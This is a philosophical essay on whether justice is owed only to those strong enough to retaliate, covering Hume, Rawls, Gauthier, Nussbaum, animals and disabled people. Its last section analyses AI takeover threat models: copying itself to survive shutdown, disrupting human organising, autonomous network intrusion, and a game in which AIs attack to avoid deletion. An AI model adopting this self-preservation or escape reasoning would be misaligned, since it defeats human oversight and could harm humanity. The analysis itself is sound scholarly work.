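People who will be born in 200 years have less power over us than Hume's creatures, who could at least plead. They can neither harm nor help us, and they do not meet Rawls's condition of living at the same time as us. Rawls still thinks we have duties of justice to them. Under his just savings principle, each generation should pass on enough capital, including knowledge and culture as well as machines, for its successors to establish and keep just institutions.

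The veil alone does not produce this result. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. Mogensen points out in *The good news about just saving* that, on these assumptions, it seems they would save nothing. Suppose each generation starts with 100 units, and every unit it saves gives the next generation 2 more. If earlier people saved 20, the parties' generation has 140 and can keep it all or save 20 and keep 120. If earlier people saved nothing, the choice is between keeping 100 and keeping 80. Either way, saving leaves the parties' generation with 20 fewer units, and their decision cannot change what earlier people saved.

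In the first edition, Rawls solved this by changing the parties' motives. He supposed that they care about their descendants for at least two generations, as heads of families do. Each party then compares what he would save for his children with what he would feel entitled to claim from his parents, and looks for a saving rate that seems fair from both sides.

This assumption protects future people only because earlier people are fond of them. Pomona College's *Rawls’s informal presentation* (2012), a set of course notes, uses the example of poisoning the air and water. Poisoning people three generations away is as bad as poisoning people two away, but the assumption covers only two. A slow enough poison would give the parties no reason to object. The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, in which the parties take no interest in one another's interests. Affection for descendants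 resembles the kindness Hume thought we owed his creatures, and is no more reliable.

In his later work, Rawls instead required the parties to choose a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed, so they no longer need to care about their grandchildren. In the example, if every generation saves 20 units, each one after the first starts with 140 and keeps 120, compared with 100 if nobody saves. Anyone who wants his predecessors to have followed this rule must therefore accept it for himself.

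Only the first generation loses, since it inherits nothing extra and keeps 80. This is a serious difficulty for Rawls, whose parties usually try to make the worst position as good as possible. They would then choose no saving, which makes the worst position 100 instead of 80. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024) defends the later version against the charge that it disregards the first generation, arguing that the parties would adopt the opposite rule and pick the principle with the best possible outcome, here 120. This rule produces saving, but it is a surprising choice for parties who are otherwise so cautious.

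*The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle* (2019) argues that the change is an improvement because previous generations have a more tangible existence and identity than people not yet born. This may well help people feel the force of the duty, although those who benefit from it are still the unborn. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (2016) accepts that justice as reciprocity seems not to apply between generations that never overlap, and proposes adding "sustainability of values" to the primary goods, which Rawls assumes everyone in the original position wants. Paden, in *Rawls’s Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, bases the principle on the parties' sense of justice.

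Rawls also limits what the living must give. They need not save more to make later people richer once just institutions are secure. But they may not give less weight to the interests of future people merely because those people come later, which Rawls says would be taking advantage of their own position in time. He even treats the weakness of future people as a reason to be suspicious of voters' decisions about how much to save, which are "all the more open to question" because the people they may injure are absent. Hume, by contrast, thought that justice would not restrain us in dealing with creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

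The savings principle is strong evidence that Rawls does not limit justice to those whose forbearance we need. A defender of the scope claim could reply that every generation except the first has also benefited from earlier saving, while a permanently dominant group has received no comparable benefit. But the parties in the original position do not know whether they belong to such a group. If the veil hid whether they were Hume's creatures or the people who rule them, they would have as much reason to protect the creatures as to protect later generations.

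### Why a strong party would comply

A generation that inherits 140 units could keep them all, and nobody could punish it. The same is true of anyone strong enough to ignore the rest. Rawls says that the strong still have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them, and to help create such institutions when this does not burden them too much. The duty does not depend on consent, so the armed man cannot escape it by saying he never agreed to anything. The parties in the original position choose an unconditional duty because it makes just institutions more stable. If people had to work out who had voluntarily accepted the benefits of society, they would trust one another less and rely more on force.

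Rawls appeals to the sense of justice to explain why people would act on this duty. For him, a conception of justice is stable if people who grow up under it come to want to support it. Those people do not keep looking for a chance to break the rules. Rawls thinks nobody can keep a sense of justice while being ready to act unjustly whenever it benefits them. In the *Restatement*, he warns against confusing this stability with a balance of political forces.

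He also asks whether having this desire is good for the person who has it, and gives four main reasons to think it is in a just society. A person who only pretends to be just has to keep up the pretence, and so loses spontaneity and peace of mind. His cheating may hurt people he loves, because someone who cheats on his taxes, for example, cannot choose who bears the loss. He cuts himself off from the shared life of a society whose members achieve much more together than any of them could alone. And he fails to express his nature as a free and equal rational being.

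Most of these reasons weaken as a person becomes stronger. Someone who can take what he wants openly has nothing to hide, and one strong enough to choose his victims can spare his friends. The argument from shared life depends on the fact that no human being can develop all his powers alone, which might not be true of a being with much greater powers and much more time. Only the argument about expressing one's nature is unaffected by strength, and it works only for someone who already sees himself as one equal among others.

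Rawls does not claim to persuade an egoist. He grants that some people might not benefit from having a sense of justice, even in a just society, writing that "their nature is their misfortune". Others may still require them to comply, with penalties if necessary, because everyone gains when the rest keep the rules. But penalties work only on people whom others can punish. If someone who gains nothing from a sense of justice is also stronger than everyone else together, Rawls can still say that he acts wrongly, but no one can force him to comply. The theory therefore still relies partly on rough equality, as a safeguard for when moral education fails.

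### What moral learning requires of the learner

Rawls describes moral learning in three stages, each with its own psychological law. A child whose parents plainly love him comes to love and trust them, and feels guilty when he disobeys. As he grows up, he joins groups such as a school or a team. If their rules are just and the other members visibly do their part, he comes to trust them and regard them as friends. Finally, when he sees that just institutions have benefited him and those he cares about, he comes to want to uphold the principles behind them, even for the sake of strangers.

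The three laws share what Rawls calls a tendency "to answer in kind". People become attached to those who evidently mean to do them good. He thinks that beings who answered love with hate either never existed or soon died out. He suggests that a sense of justice evolved because it helped creatures who lived long lives in stable groups and depended on one another. Because this is a claim about human beings and their ancestors, it gives no reason to expect the same tendency in a being that never had to live with equals.

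The account also assumes that the learner starts out weak. Rawls describes the parents as "imposing and powerful persons" in the child's world, and their care matters to the child because he needs it. A being invulnerable and self-sufficient from the start would have little to be grateful for. It might also never learn to see things from other people's point of view, a skill that Rawls observes even a manipulator needs "if he lacks overwhelming force".

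Power is less of a problem when someone acquires it after a good upbringing. Suppose the farmers in the valley find an abandoned baby, raise him with love and treat him fairly, and at thirty he finds the armour that no knife can pierce. If Rawls is right, by then he wants to be just for its own sake, and the armour removes neither that desire nor his love for the people who raised him. A stranger who arrives already wearing the armour may have no such desire, and the farmers would have to hope that someone else had raised him well.

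## Animals, disabled people and conquered peoples: those who cannot retaliate

If people owe justice only to those who are roughly their equals in power, they owe none to those who most need its protection. Farmers have little power over a man in armour, but they can withhold their grain. A hen in a crowded shed, a person born with a severe disability and a people disarmed by their conquerors may have no way to punish mistreatment, and nothing to offer that the strong could not take by force.

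This is the main objection to the scope claim. Three statements cannot all be true:

1. People owe justice only to those whose forbearance or cooperation they need.
2. Some beings are so weak that the strong need neither their forbearance nor their cooperation.
3. The strong owe justice to at least some of these beings.

Hume and Gauthier reject statement 3 and accept that some beings have no claim to justice. Hobbes comes close to rejecting statement 2, at least for human beings, since he holds that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. In *Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009), Stark replies that this is plainly false of children and people with severe impairments, who depend on others to meet their basic needs. Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum all reject statement 1, for different reasons.

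### Barry on explaining and justifying

In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry treats Hume's conditions as a theory of when moral constraints actually work. He suggests that they explain a good deal of history without justifying any of it. The stronger side had little to fear when victors in battle killed, raped and enslaved the people they had defeated, and when European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia. Human beings have treated other animals in much the same way, also with little to fear.

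On this reading, Hume was right about what motivates people to act justly but wrong to limit justice to dealings with those who can retaliate. A settler who could take land without fear of reprisal had no selfish reason to hold back, but it does not follow that he did nothing unjust. Barry thinks people's endless capacity to invent justifications for such cruelty, from religious doctrines to "scientific" racism, may be even more discreditable than the cruelty itself. Hume's limit on justice could easily become another of these justifications, since it implies that victims too weak to retaliate cannot be treated unjustly.

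Barry argues that no theory based on mutual forbearance can give people direct duties to animals, which protect animals for their own sake and not as a by-product of human interests. A sheepdog can learn not to bite, which benefits people, but the dog is not keeping its side of a bargain. Barry instead asks which rules would survive impartial appraisal. He quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who pointed out that people already consider the interests of young children, who cannot make moral choices either.

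Barry sees no reason in principle why Rawls's original position could not protect animals. Its members would represent all beings that can feel, without knowing which species they themselves belonged to. He admits that negotiations aboard Noah's Ark sound bizarre, but finds them hardly more far-fetched than a meeting of everyone who will ever live, which other philosophers had proposed. Animals cannot negotiate, but neither can infants, and somebody could represent both.

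He nevertheless doubts that the device would help much. Someone choosing rules without knowing whether she is a human being, a cat or a flea would hardly know where to begin. Philosophers who try it produce arguments such as "if I were a bear, I would suffer from bear-baiting". Such arguments add nothing to the fact that bears suffer from it, and they distract from that fact by raising the puzzle of how a person could be a bear.

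Barry also discusses David Richards, an American philosopher who built a similar theory in 1971. Richards let people with severe mental disabilities into his original position but kept animals out. He held that the veil of ignorance hides only morally irrelevant facts, such as race, sex and talent. If species were one of these facts, moral principles would have to treat a human being and a hen exactly alike, which Barry considers absurd. But Barry points out that the veil need not hide only morally irrelevant facts. People who do not know their nationality may still choose rules that give them stronger duties to fellow citizens than to foreigners. Likewise, parties who did not know their species could give the vote only to human beings and still forbid anyone to keep hens in misery.

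Barry prefers the weakest premise that supports the conclusion. Singer's principle, which gives equal weight to the equal interests of every sentient being, is very demanding, and many people reject it. But giving animals' suffering even a little weight against human interests is enough to condemn much of what happens on farms and in laboratories, whereas mutual advantage gives that suffering none of its own.

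### Buchanan on who counts as a contributor

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan described the disagreement more generally in a 1990 article (reprinted in part in Farrelly, *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004). In what Buchanan calls justice as reciprocity, people's rights depend on their strategic capacities, meaning their ability to harm others and to contribute to what everyone produces together. In subject-centred justice, rights depend on other features of the person, such as her needs or her capacity to reason.

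Hume relies on the ability to harm, whereas Gauthier relies on the ability to contribute. If an army disarms a people and sends them to work in its mines, they cannot hurt their masters, but they produce a great deal. Gauthier's theory still does not protect them. Buchanan cites Gauthier's example of purple people and green people, in which morality does not restrict what the purples do to the greens if the purples can gain from them without giving anything back. Gauthier accepts that a stronger party may benefit most from coercion and "would have no reason to refrain". His proviso against profiting from coercion does not help the miners, because it binds only people who expect to gain by cooperating. The theory therefore protects people who are able to refuse to contribute, and that ability is itself a kind of power.

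Buchanan distinguishes justice as reciprocity from a similar but more modest claim. If ten people build a boat together, it is plausible that only they have a claim to a share in it. Everyone, including people who cannot work, could still have a right to some of society's resources. Justice as reciprocity denies that right to those who cannot work. If it covers all rights, not just shares of wealth, an army that tested bullets on people who could never contribute would not violate their rights.

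Buchanan argues that societies partly decide who can contribute. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may struggle in a society that relies on written contracts and instructions, but could be a full member of a band of hunters. More capable people often gain from a complicated system, while less capable people would do better in a simpler one. Choosing between the two means deciding whose interests matter more, which is a question of justice. Justice as reciprocity cannot settle that question, because it covers only what contributors owe one another once the system is in place.

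Official definitions can have a similar effect. Silvers and Stein, in a 2007 review of Nussbaum's work, note that the American Social Security system defines disability as being unable to work. People who meet this definition are therefore classed as non-contributors, even if they could contribute under other arrangements.

A defender of reciprocity could reply that whoever has bargaining power at the start may choose the system. This reply is consistent, but it would let capable people choose a system in which others are useless, and then owe them nothing because they are useless.

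### Nussbaum's charge against Rawls

Rawls did not let threats set the terms of justice, but in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that his theory still excludes those who cannot retaliate. Her *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) describes Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and other people have to wash, dress and feed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* notes that philosophers have often seen people with intellectual disabilities as a "limit case" for contract theories.

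Rawls's parties know that their strength and intelligence fall within the normal range. They choose principles for citizens who can cooperate fully over a complete life, and Rawls leaves everyone else's needs to the legislature, after the basic institutions are in place. Nussbaum blames this partly on Hume's condition of rough equality, which she thinks Rawls never gave up, and partly on Kant's view that people's worth comes from their reason. People who cooperate for mutual advantage have no reason to include someone whose care will cost more than she can produce. The veil of ignorance does not help Sesha, because the parties already know that they do not represent anyone like her.

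The order of decisions matters. Suppose a town designs its schools, courts and buses for people who can climb stairs, and only then asks what it owes to people in wheelchairs. It will probably add a few ramps and decide that anything more is too expensive. If the town had included wheelchair users from the start, the same money might have bought buildings that everyone could enter.

Rawls's assumption also fits most lives badly. Everyone begins as a helpless infant, and many people become dependent again through illness or old age. Nussbaum cites a 1998 estimate that 22.4 million American households, nearly one in four, were caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Yet Rawls does not include care among the primary goods that his parties distribute.

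In *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, Nussbaum (2005) makes the same charge about poor countries. She cites United Nations figures showing that the income gap between the richest and poorest countries grew from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to 72 to 1 in 1992. A contract for mutual advantage gives the rich countries little reason to share their wealth. Rawls's contract between nations also takes each country's internal institutions as settled. Where a government excludes much of its population, the state's representative is unlikely to represent the people excluded. A conquered people living under its conquerors' government would be in this position.

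### Dignity and capabilities

Nussbaum's alternative starts from dignity. She lists ten capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as living a life of normal length, moving about safely, forming attachments and playing. A just society secures an adequate level of each for everyone, and having more of one does not make up for too little of another. Nussbaum thinks human dignity is the dignity of a needy animal and does not depend on being productive or good at reasoning. Sesha therefore has the same claims as anyone else, and other sentient animals have claims suited to their own ways of living.

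Including so many beings creates conflicts between them. Cripps (2010), in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World*, examines several, such as that between tigers and the gazelles they kill. Nussbaum suggests harmless substitutes for hunting, such as the ball on a rope that the Bronx Zoo gave its tiger, and would even consider protecting wild gazelles if people could do it without causing more harm than good. She calls medical experiments on animals a tragic conflict. She is reluctant either to forbid them or to admit that human interests count for more, but Cripps argues that she has to do one or the other, because she would forbid the same experiments on unwilling people.

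Lowry (2018), in *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism*, worries that Nussbaum's theory guarantees people enough but not fairness. Suppose two people have the same income and adequate housing, but one has a worse home because she must spend part of her budget making it accessible. Under Nussbaum's theory, this is not an affront to her dignity, although it seems unfair. Lowry would therefore use human vulnerability to justify a basic level of protection for everyone, and something closer to Rawls's theory to judge inequalities above that level.

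Neither objection is a reason to return to statement 1, that people owe justice only to those they need. The conflicts Cripps describes arise because animals' interests matter, and Lowry wants disabled people to have more than Nussbaum guarantees them.

### Whether a contract can include everyone

Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, disputed Nussbaum's charge in a 2006 review of her book. According to Stark's *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009), Freeman argued that Rawls's theory does not deny justice to people with severe cognitive disabilities or treat their claims as secondary.

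Stark's work on cooperation gives this defence some support. Stark points out that Rawls compares each person's share with an equal division, whereas Gauthier compares it with what the person could get without an agreement. Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody can tell whether she would do better by dominating the others, so the parties have reason to agree whether or not people are roughly equal in ability. Stark concludes that Rawls's theory does not need the condition of rough equality, and notes that he leaves it out of his account of the circumstances of justice in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

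In that book, however, Rawls assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully, which has much the same effect. Stark thinks the assumption has a legitimate purpose, because people who work together need protection from exploitation by one another, while people who cannot work need protection from neglect. The two groups may therefore need different principles. On her reading, Rawls's theory provides principles only for people who can cooperate. His rule for dividing wealth is compatible with Sesha having a claim to justice, but it does not specify what she should get. Stark rejects his reason for postponing cases like Sesha's, because principles that suit people who can cooperate may not suit those who cannot, and both groups have to live under them.

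Stark's proposal works well for someone with a severe physical disability, who can judge for herself whether a principle treats her fairly. It is less clear how anyone could justify a principle to Sesha. A trustee might accept it for her, but Nussbaum objects that Sesha's interests would then matter only because fully rational people happened to care about them. Stark replies that Nussbaum has the same problem, because she wants reasonable people with different religions and philosophies to agree on her list, and Sesha cannot take part in that agreement either. Stark also argues that if the ability to reason is one source of dignity, as Nussbaum believes, a government owes people who can reason principles that they have reason to accept. She thinks a contract, unlike intuitions about dignity, can show that they have such reason.

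Nussbaum's objection to trustees seems too strong. A court may appoint a guardian for an infant because the infant already has rights, and the guardian must protect them whether or not he is fond of the child. But then those rights do not come from anyone's need for the infant's cooperation. A contract with trustees can therefore include Sesha, provided the theory has already given up statement 1.

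In *Justice through Trust*, Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis (2005) call the exclusion of disabled people the "outlier problem" and suggest treating the social contract as a way of building trust instead of a bargain. Someone who could never bargain may still trust the people who look after her, and they may want to deserve her trust. In *The Disabled Contract*, Beaudry calls this the best contractarian argument for counting people with severe intellectual disabilities as contributors. But in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, he concludes that such strategies either fail to give these people a secure moral status or make that status depend on something else.

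Trust is a particularly doubtful basis for justice when people have reason to withhold it. Conquered people have every reason to distrust their conquerors, but it would be strange if their distrust released the conquerors from having to treat them justly.

### When nobody powerful cares

Defenders of mutual advantage can try to protect the weak without giving up their theory. One such weak person might be a girl in a state institution who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth. Her parents are dead, nobody visits her, and she will never be able to work. The people who govern the country do not care about her and would lose nothing if the staff neglected her.

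One defence is that the weak are protected indirectly, because powerful people care about them and would resent their mistreatment. Such protection often works. In 1972, American advocates for children with mental disabilities won court cases in Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia against school systems that had excluded these children. In 1975, Congress gave such children a national right to suitable free education. Adults campaigned for these changes on behalf of children who could not have done so themselves.

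The same defence works much less well for animals. Richards assumed that his contracting parties would know that people generally sympathise with animals, and that cruelty to animals goes with cruelty to people. Barry replies that this sympathy varies a great deal between times and places, and goes mainly to pets. Most of the suffering that people inflict on animals is a by-product of pursuing profit or scientific publications, so someone who works in a poultry shed or laboratory need not be cruel. Indirect protection therefore helps pets more than farmed animals.

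If people owed the girl in the institution good treatment only for her parents' sake, they stopped owing it when her parents died. This explanation also implies that, while her parents were alive, any neglect would have wronged them rather than her, even though she would have gone hungry.

A rule that able people enforced against one another, as in the models of Sugden and Vanderschraaf, could protect the girl. *Liberal Dependency Care versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice* compares justice as Hume understands it to an arch that collapses if some of its stones are too weak to carry their load. The comparison explains why she cannot help hold up the arch, but an arch can also shelter people who are not part of it. The models show how such a rule could last once it existed, but nobody with power in her country wants to introduce one.

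Another defence is that people who are strong now would support care for the weak as insurance, since they may become weak themselves. Gauthier wrote that the aged are not the main problem for his theory because they "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity". Suppose a town has 100 workers, and each year two of them have accidents and need 30 units of care each. To insure against this, each worker must contribute 0.6 units a year. If the town also has five people who have been disabled since birth, and each needs 30 units of care a year, covering them as well raises each worker's contribution to 2.1 units. The workers know they were not born disabled, so the extra 1.5 units does not insure them against anything.

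The workers would have reason to pay the extra amount if they had to decide without knowing whether they had been born disabled. Richards included people with severe mental disabilities in his original position because any of the parties might turn out to be one of them. But real workers do know, and asking them to ignore what they know means asking them to be impartial. Insurance gives nobody a selfish reason to protect hens, because nobody can become one. It could give conquerors a reason for restraint, since their own empire could fall. The Melians made this argument to the Athenians, who decided to take the risk.

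No theory could make indifferent officials look after the girl. But if her protection depends on other people's affection or their fear of becoming like her, the officials' indifference removes the duty as well as the motive to fulfil it. For Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum, the officials would be treating her unjustly even if nobody made them stop.

Some defenders may answer that duties outside justice can be just as strict. Sugden reads Hume's duties of humanity this way. Rawls wrote that cruelty to animals is certainly wrong and that their capacity for pleasure and pain clearly imposes "duties of compassion and humanity". This defence is much better than the other two because it implies that neglecting the girl is wrong even though nobody powerful cares about her. But Gauthier cannot use it, because his theory has no place for duties that do not assume reciprocity.

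Duties of compassion can also leave future people less protected than animals, an odd result that Barry observes in the first version of Rawls's theory. If the living did not care about their remote descendants, their only reason not to poison the planet would be that doing so would almost certainly hurt animals too.

The larger difficulty is explaining how a strict duty of humanity differs from a duty of justice. If the officials owe the girl food and shelter, and a court may force them to provide it, she has most of what people want from justice. If no court may force them, she is still at their mercy. In either case the duty comes from her needs and her capacity to suffer, not from anything she could do to or for the officials. A defender would have to explain why her needs can make it wrong to starve her but cannot give her a right to food.

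He might reply that justice concerns only how people divide what they have produced together. Buchanan allows that contributing to a joint project can give people special claims to its product. But if justice were limited to those claims, settlers who killed people with whom they had never produced anything would also have committed some wrong other than injustice.

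## Artificial agents far stronger than people

Hume asked what people would owe to rational creatures too weak to resist them. Humans would be in the position of those creatures if artificial agents, meaning computer systems that make and carry out their own plans, became so capable that nobody could stop them or retaliate effectively.

On Hume's account, the agents would owe people gentle usage but not justice. They could move a city's inhabitants out to build a power station on the site, provided they housed and fed them decently elsewhere. This would not be theft, because people would have no property rights against the agents.

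Readers who accepted Hume's conclusion about the creatures may like it less when people are the weaker party. Their dislike does not refute him, since people can dislike an arrangement that treats them justly. But reversing the case removes a bias, because Hume and his readers considered it as members of the stronger species and, like his Europeans in America, stood to gain from the answer. Anyone who thinks that people would still own their houses in the reversed case must base that right on something other than the ability to fight back, and it is hard to find a basis that covers people but excludes rational beings weaker than they are.

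### Sleep, bodies, numbers and need

Rough equality among people depends on four facts. Strong people have to sleep, anyone can be physically injured, weak people can join forces, and everyone needs work that others do. An advanced artificial agent would probably not need sleep or have a body that can be injured as a person's can. It could make joining forces less useful to weaker people, and it might eventually not need anyone else's work.

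An operator may have to shut a computer down for repairs, but a second copy of the same program can keep running elsewhere, so the agent need never be off its guard. Copying also makes the agent harder to kill than Hobbes's strong man, who had only one body. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given copy. If the agent has ten copies in different places, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is 65 per cent. With fifty copies it is 99.5 per cent, and a survivor can make more. However, copies share their weaknesses, so a fault that disables one may disable all fifty, in which case these figures greatly overstate the agent's chance of survival.

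People could still combine against such an agent, and there are more than eight billion of them. But their numbers matter less if the agent can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, observe that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate, whereas people have to overcome their distrust of one another. People also organise over computer networks, which a capable agent might read or disrupt. It could then stop the first people who tried to organise against it, before others joined them.

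People will also find it hard to join forces against a plan they cannot understand. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard gave a modern version of this claim, pointing out that people share the same daily skills and can learn one another's languages. He expected AI and enhanced human brains to end this equality, and the most intelligent to speak languages that the rest could never learn.

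Mutual need is the most secure of the four for now. People make the chips that artificial agents run on, maintain the buildings that house them and supply the electricity. An agent that got rid of these people would eventually stop working, much as the man in armour would go hungry if the farmers stopped ploughing. This will remain true, however clever the agent is, until machines can do the mining, manufacturing and repairs.

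By late 2026, AI systems were better than most people at some tasks that bear directly on power. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network, whose designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

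Breaking into networks resembles what Hobbes called secret machination. An agent that can do it might copy itself to machines without their owners' knowledge, so that switching off one computer would not stop it. But those machines would still need power and repairs, which people provided in 2026, so the systems were far from the position of Hume's masters.

### What the earlier theories imply

Suppose that this dependence has ended as well, and that all the people in the world together could not resist a particular agent.

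Hobbes gives an artificial agent far stronger than people no reason to restrain itself. It would owe people nothing unless it had made a covenant with them, and even then he could not explain why it should keep the covenant. His theory may also fail for weaker artificial agents. His laws of nature are rules for self-preservation, and an agent might value its own survival only as a means to some other goal, or not at all. Threats would then affect it less predictably than they affect people.

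On Hume's theory, the agent would owe people kindness but might have no motive to be kind if it did not share their feelings. Hume also explains moral duties by the feelings of human observers, so it is unclear whether his laws of humanity would bind such an agent or only describe how people would judge it.

Hart's truisms would give the agent no reason to accept rules against killing or theft, and people would have to submit on whatever terms it offered. Hart could still say that the agent wronged them, but he would be appealing to a principle that does not come from the truisms and would not give the agent a motive to accept the rules.

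On Gauthier's theory, the agent would owe people fair terms only if it could not do as well by coercing them or by managing without them, so its duty to treat them fairly would depend on its having a motive to do so.

Rawls most clearly separates what an artificial agent would owe people from whether it would have a motive to comply. If the agent had moral personality, it would owe people full justice however strong it was, but it would have a motive to act justly only if it had acquired a sense of justice.

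If an agent is far stronger than people, its own weakness cannot give it a motive to treat them well. Other writers have looked for another motive in trade, in rivalry between agents, and in concern for people that designers build into the agent.

### Legal rights that make trade pay

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights of companies. They focus mainly on what they call moderately powerful systems, which are roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin either way. Such systems might win or lose an all-out conflict with humanity.

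Salib and Goldstein's argument begins with a conflict much like the one Hobbes described. Under existing law, an AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain one whose goals differ from the company's. That system has a reason to prevent this, since it could not achieve its goals once deleted. Because police and governments would support the company, the system also has a reason to disable them. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each either attack or leave the other alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, because a weaker blow would invite retaliation.

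| | Humans attack | Humans refrain |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs refrain | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side refrains, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had refrained. The figures are illustrative, but their order matters, and it reflects the assumptions that a successful attack is profitable and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked.

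Salib and Goldstein think punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. They also consider a law against deletion that still lets people make AIs work for them. If the law gave AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 when AIs obey and people exploit them, AIs would prefer obeying to fighting for 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone for 3,000. But if a surprise attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000 in the original game, no such law would work. It would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to stop them from fighting, which would leave humans less than 2,999. People would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would gain by attacking.

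AIs might also doubt that people would keep such a law, because people who expect AIs to become stronger have a reason to crush them early. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after Thucydides' remark that Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens made war inevitable.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an hour of computing time in return for work on a vaccine. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side and can be followed by another, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. They conclude that self-interest would then favour peace.

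Peace is less secure in this game than that conclusion suggests, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Trade has become a stable outcome, but so is war. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks at the outset, and let *V* be the total value of trading if it does not. Trading is the better choice only if

*V* > 5,000 + 1,000*p*/(1 − *p*).

If each side thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, *V* must be more than 6,000, which takes just over 2,000 trades. If each thinks the chance is 90%, it takes nearly 4,700 trades. Contract rights can therefore make trust worthwhile, but the parties still need some trust to begin with.

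Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is wrong if the discount is large enough. When a party gives each round a weight *w* compared with the one before, as in the earlier repeated games, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. At a weight of 0.999 that is 3,000, so no number of trades would be worth as much as a successful attack. For trade to be worth more, the weight has to be above 0.9994. In practice this may not matter much, because an agent that made thousands of trades a day would hardly discount each trade compared with the one before. The value of all future trade compared with what the agent could seize is more important.

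They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can help keep the peace between people who could hurt one another, but much weaker evidence that it would restrain a party with nothing to fear.

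### When people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that an agent that could do every job better than people could still gain from trading with them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers. It could steer repair robots more efficiently than people could do the repairs, but that would use computing time that it could have spent on primes.

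The argument works only if people do not consume the resource the agent is short of. An agent short of computer chips might employ people indefinitely, because people do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an agent short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

More generally, comparative advantage explains why human work would be worth having, but not why an agent would pay for it. A strong enough agent could take people's property and make them work for bare subsistence, much as the conquerors sent a disarmed people to work in their mines.

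Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show that contracts are worth little to people without protection from violence. The case also shows that a powerful body may go on destroying valuable trade when it profits from what it seizes and the losses fall on others. The Inquisition targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants, whose property it could extort. Many of these merchants disappeared, foreigners became reluctant to lend to Portuguese traders, and the country's commerce suffered.

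The game is also too favourable to trade because a successful attacker receives a single prize, whereas trade brings repeated gains. An agent that seized farms and power stations could go on using them. Suppose an agent's resources produce 60 units a year, and people's resources would produce another 40 in its hands. If trading with people adds 10 units a year, the agent has 70. If it seized everything in a war that permanently destroyed 20 units of yearly production, it would have 80. Greater patience would make war more attractive to this agent, since it would receive 10 more units than from trade every year. Trade would be better only if the yearly gain from trade plus the yearly production lost to war exceeded 40 units. Both are likely to fall as the agent becomes stronger and human work becomes less valuable to it.

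People could try to remain able to do serious damage to much stronger AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs wanted if they took over. The name comes from a Russian system that can launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders have died. With a dead hand, people could hurt a stronger party without being able to defeat it, as Hobbes's weak man could. But it would deter only an agent that could not find and disable it, and it might go off by mistake.

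Salib and Goldstein think AIs should not have a right to improve their own abilities, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, since these could upset the balance of power between AIs and people. They also acknowledge that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal makes good sense while people and AIs can still hurt or help one another. But it depends on rough equality, because it needs laws that keep the agents from becoming too strong.

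### Agents that care about people

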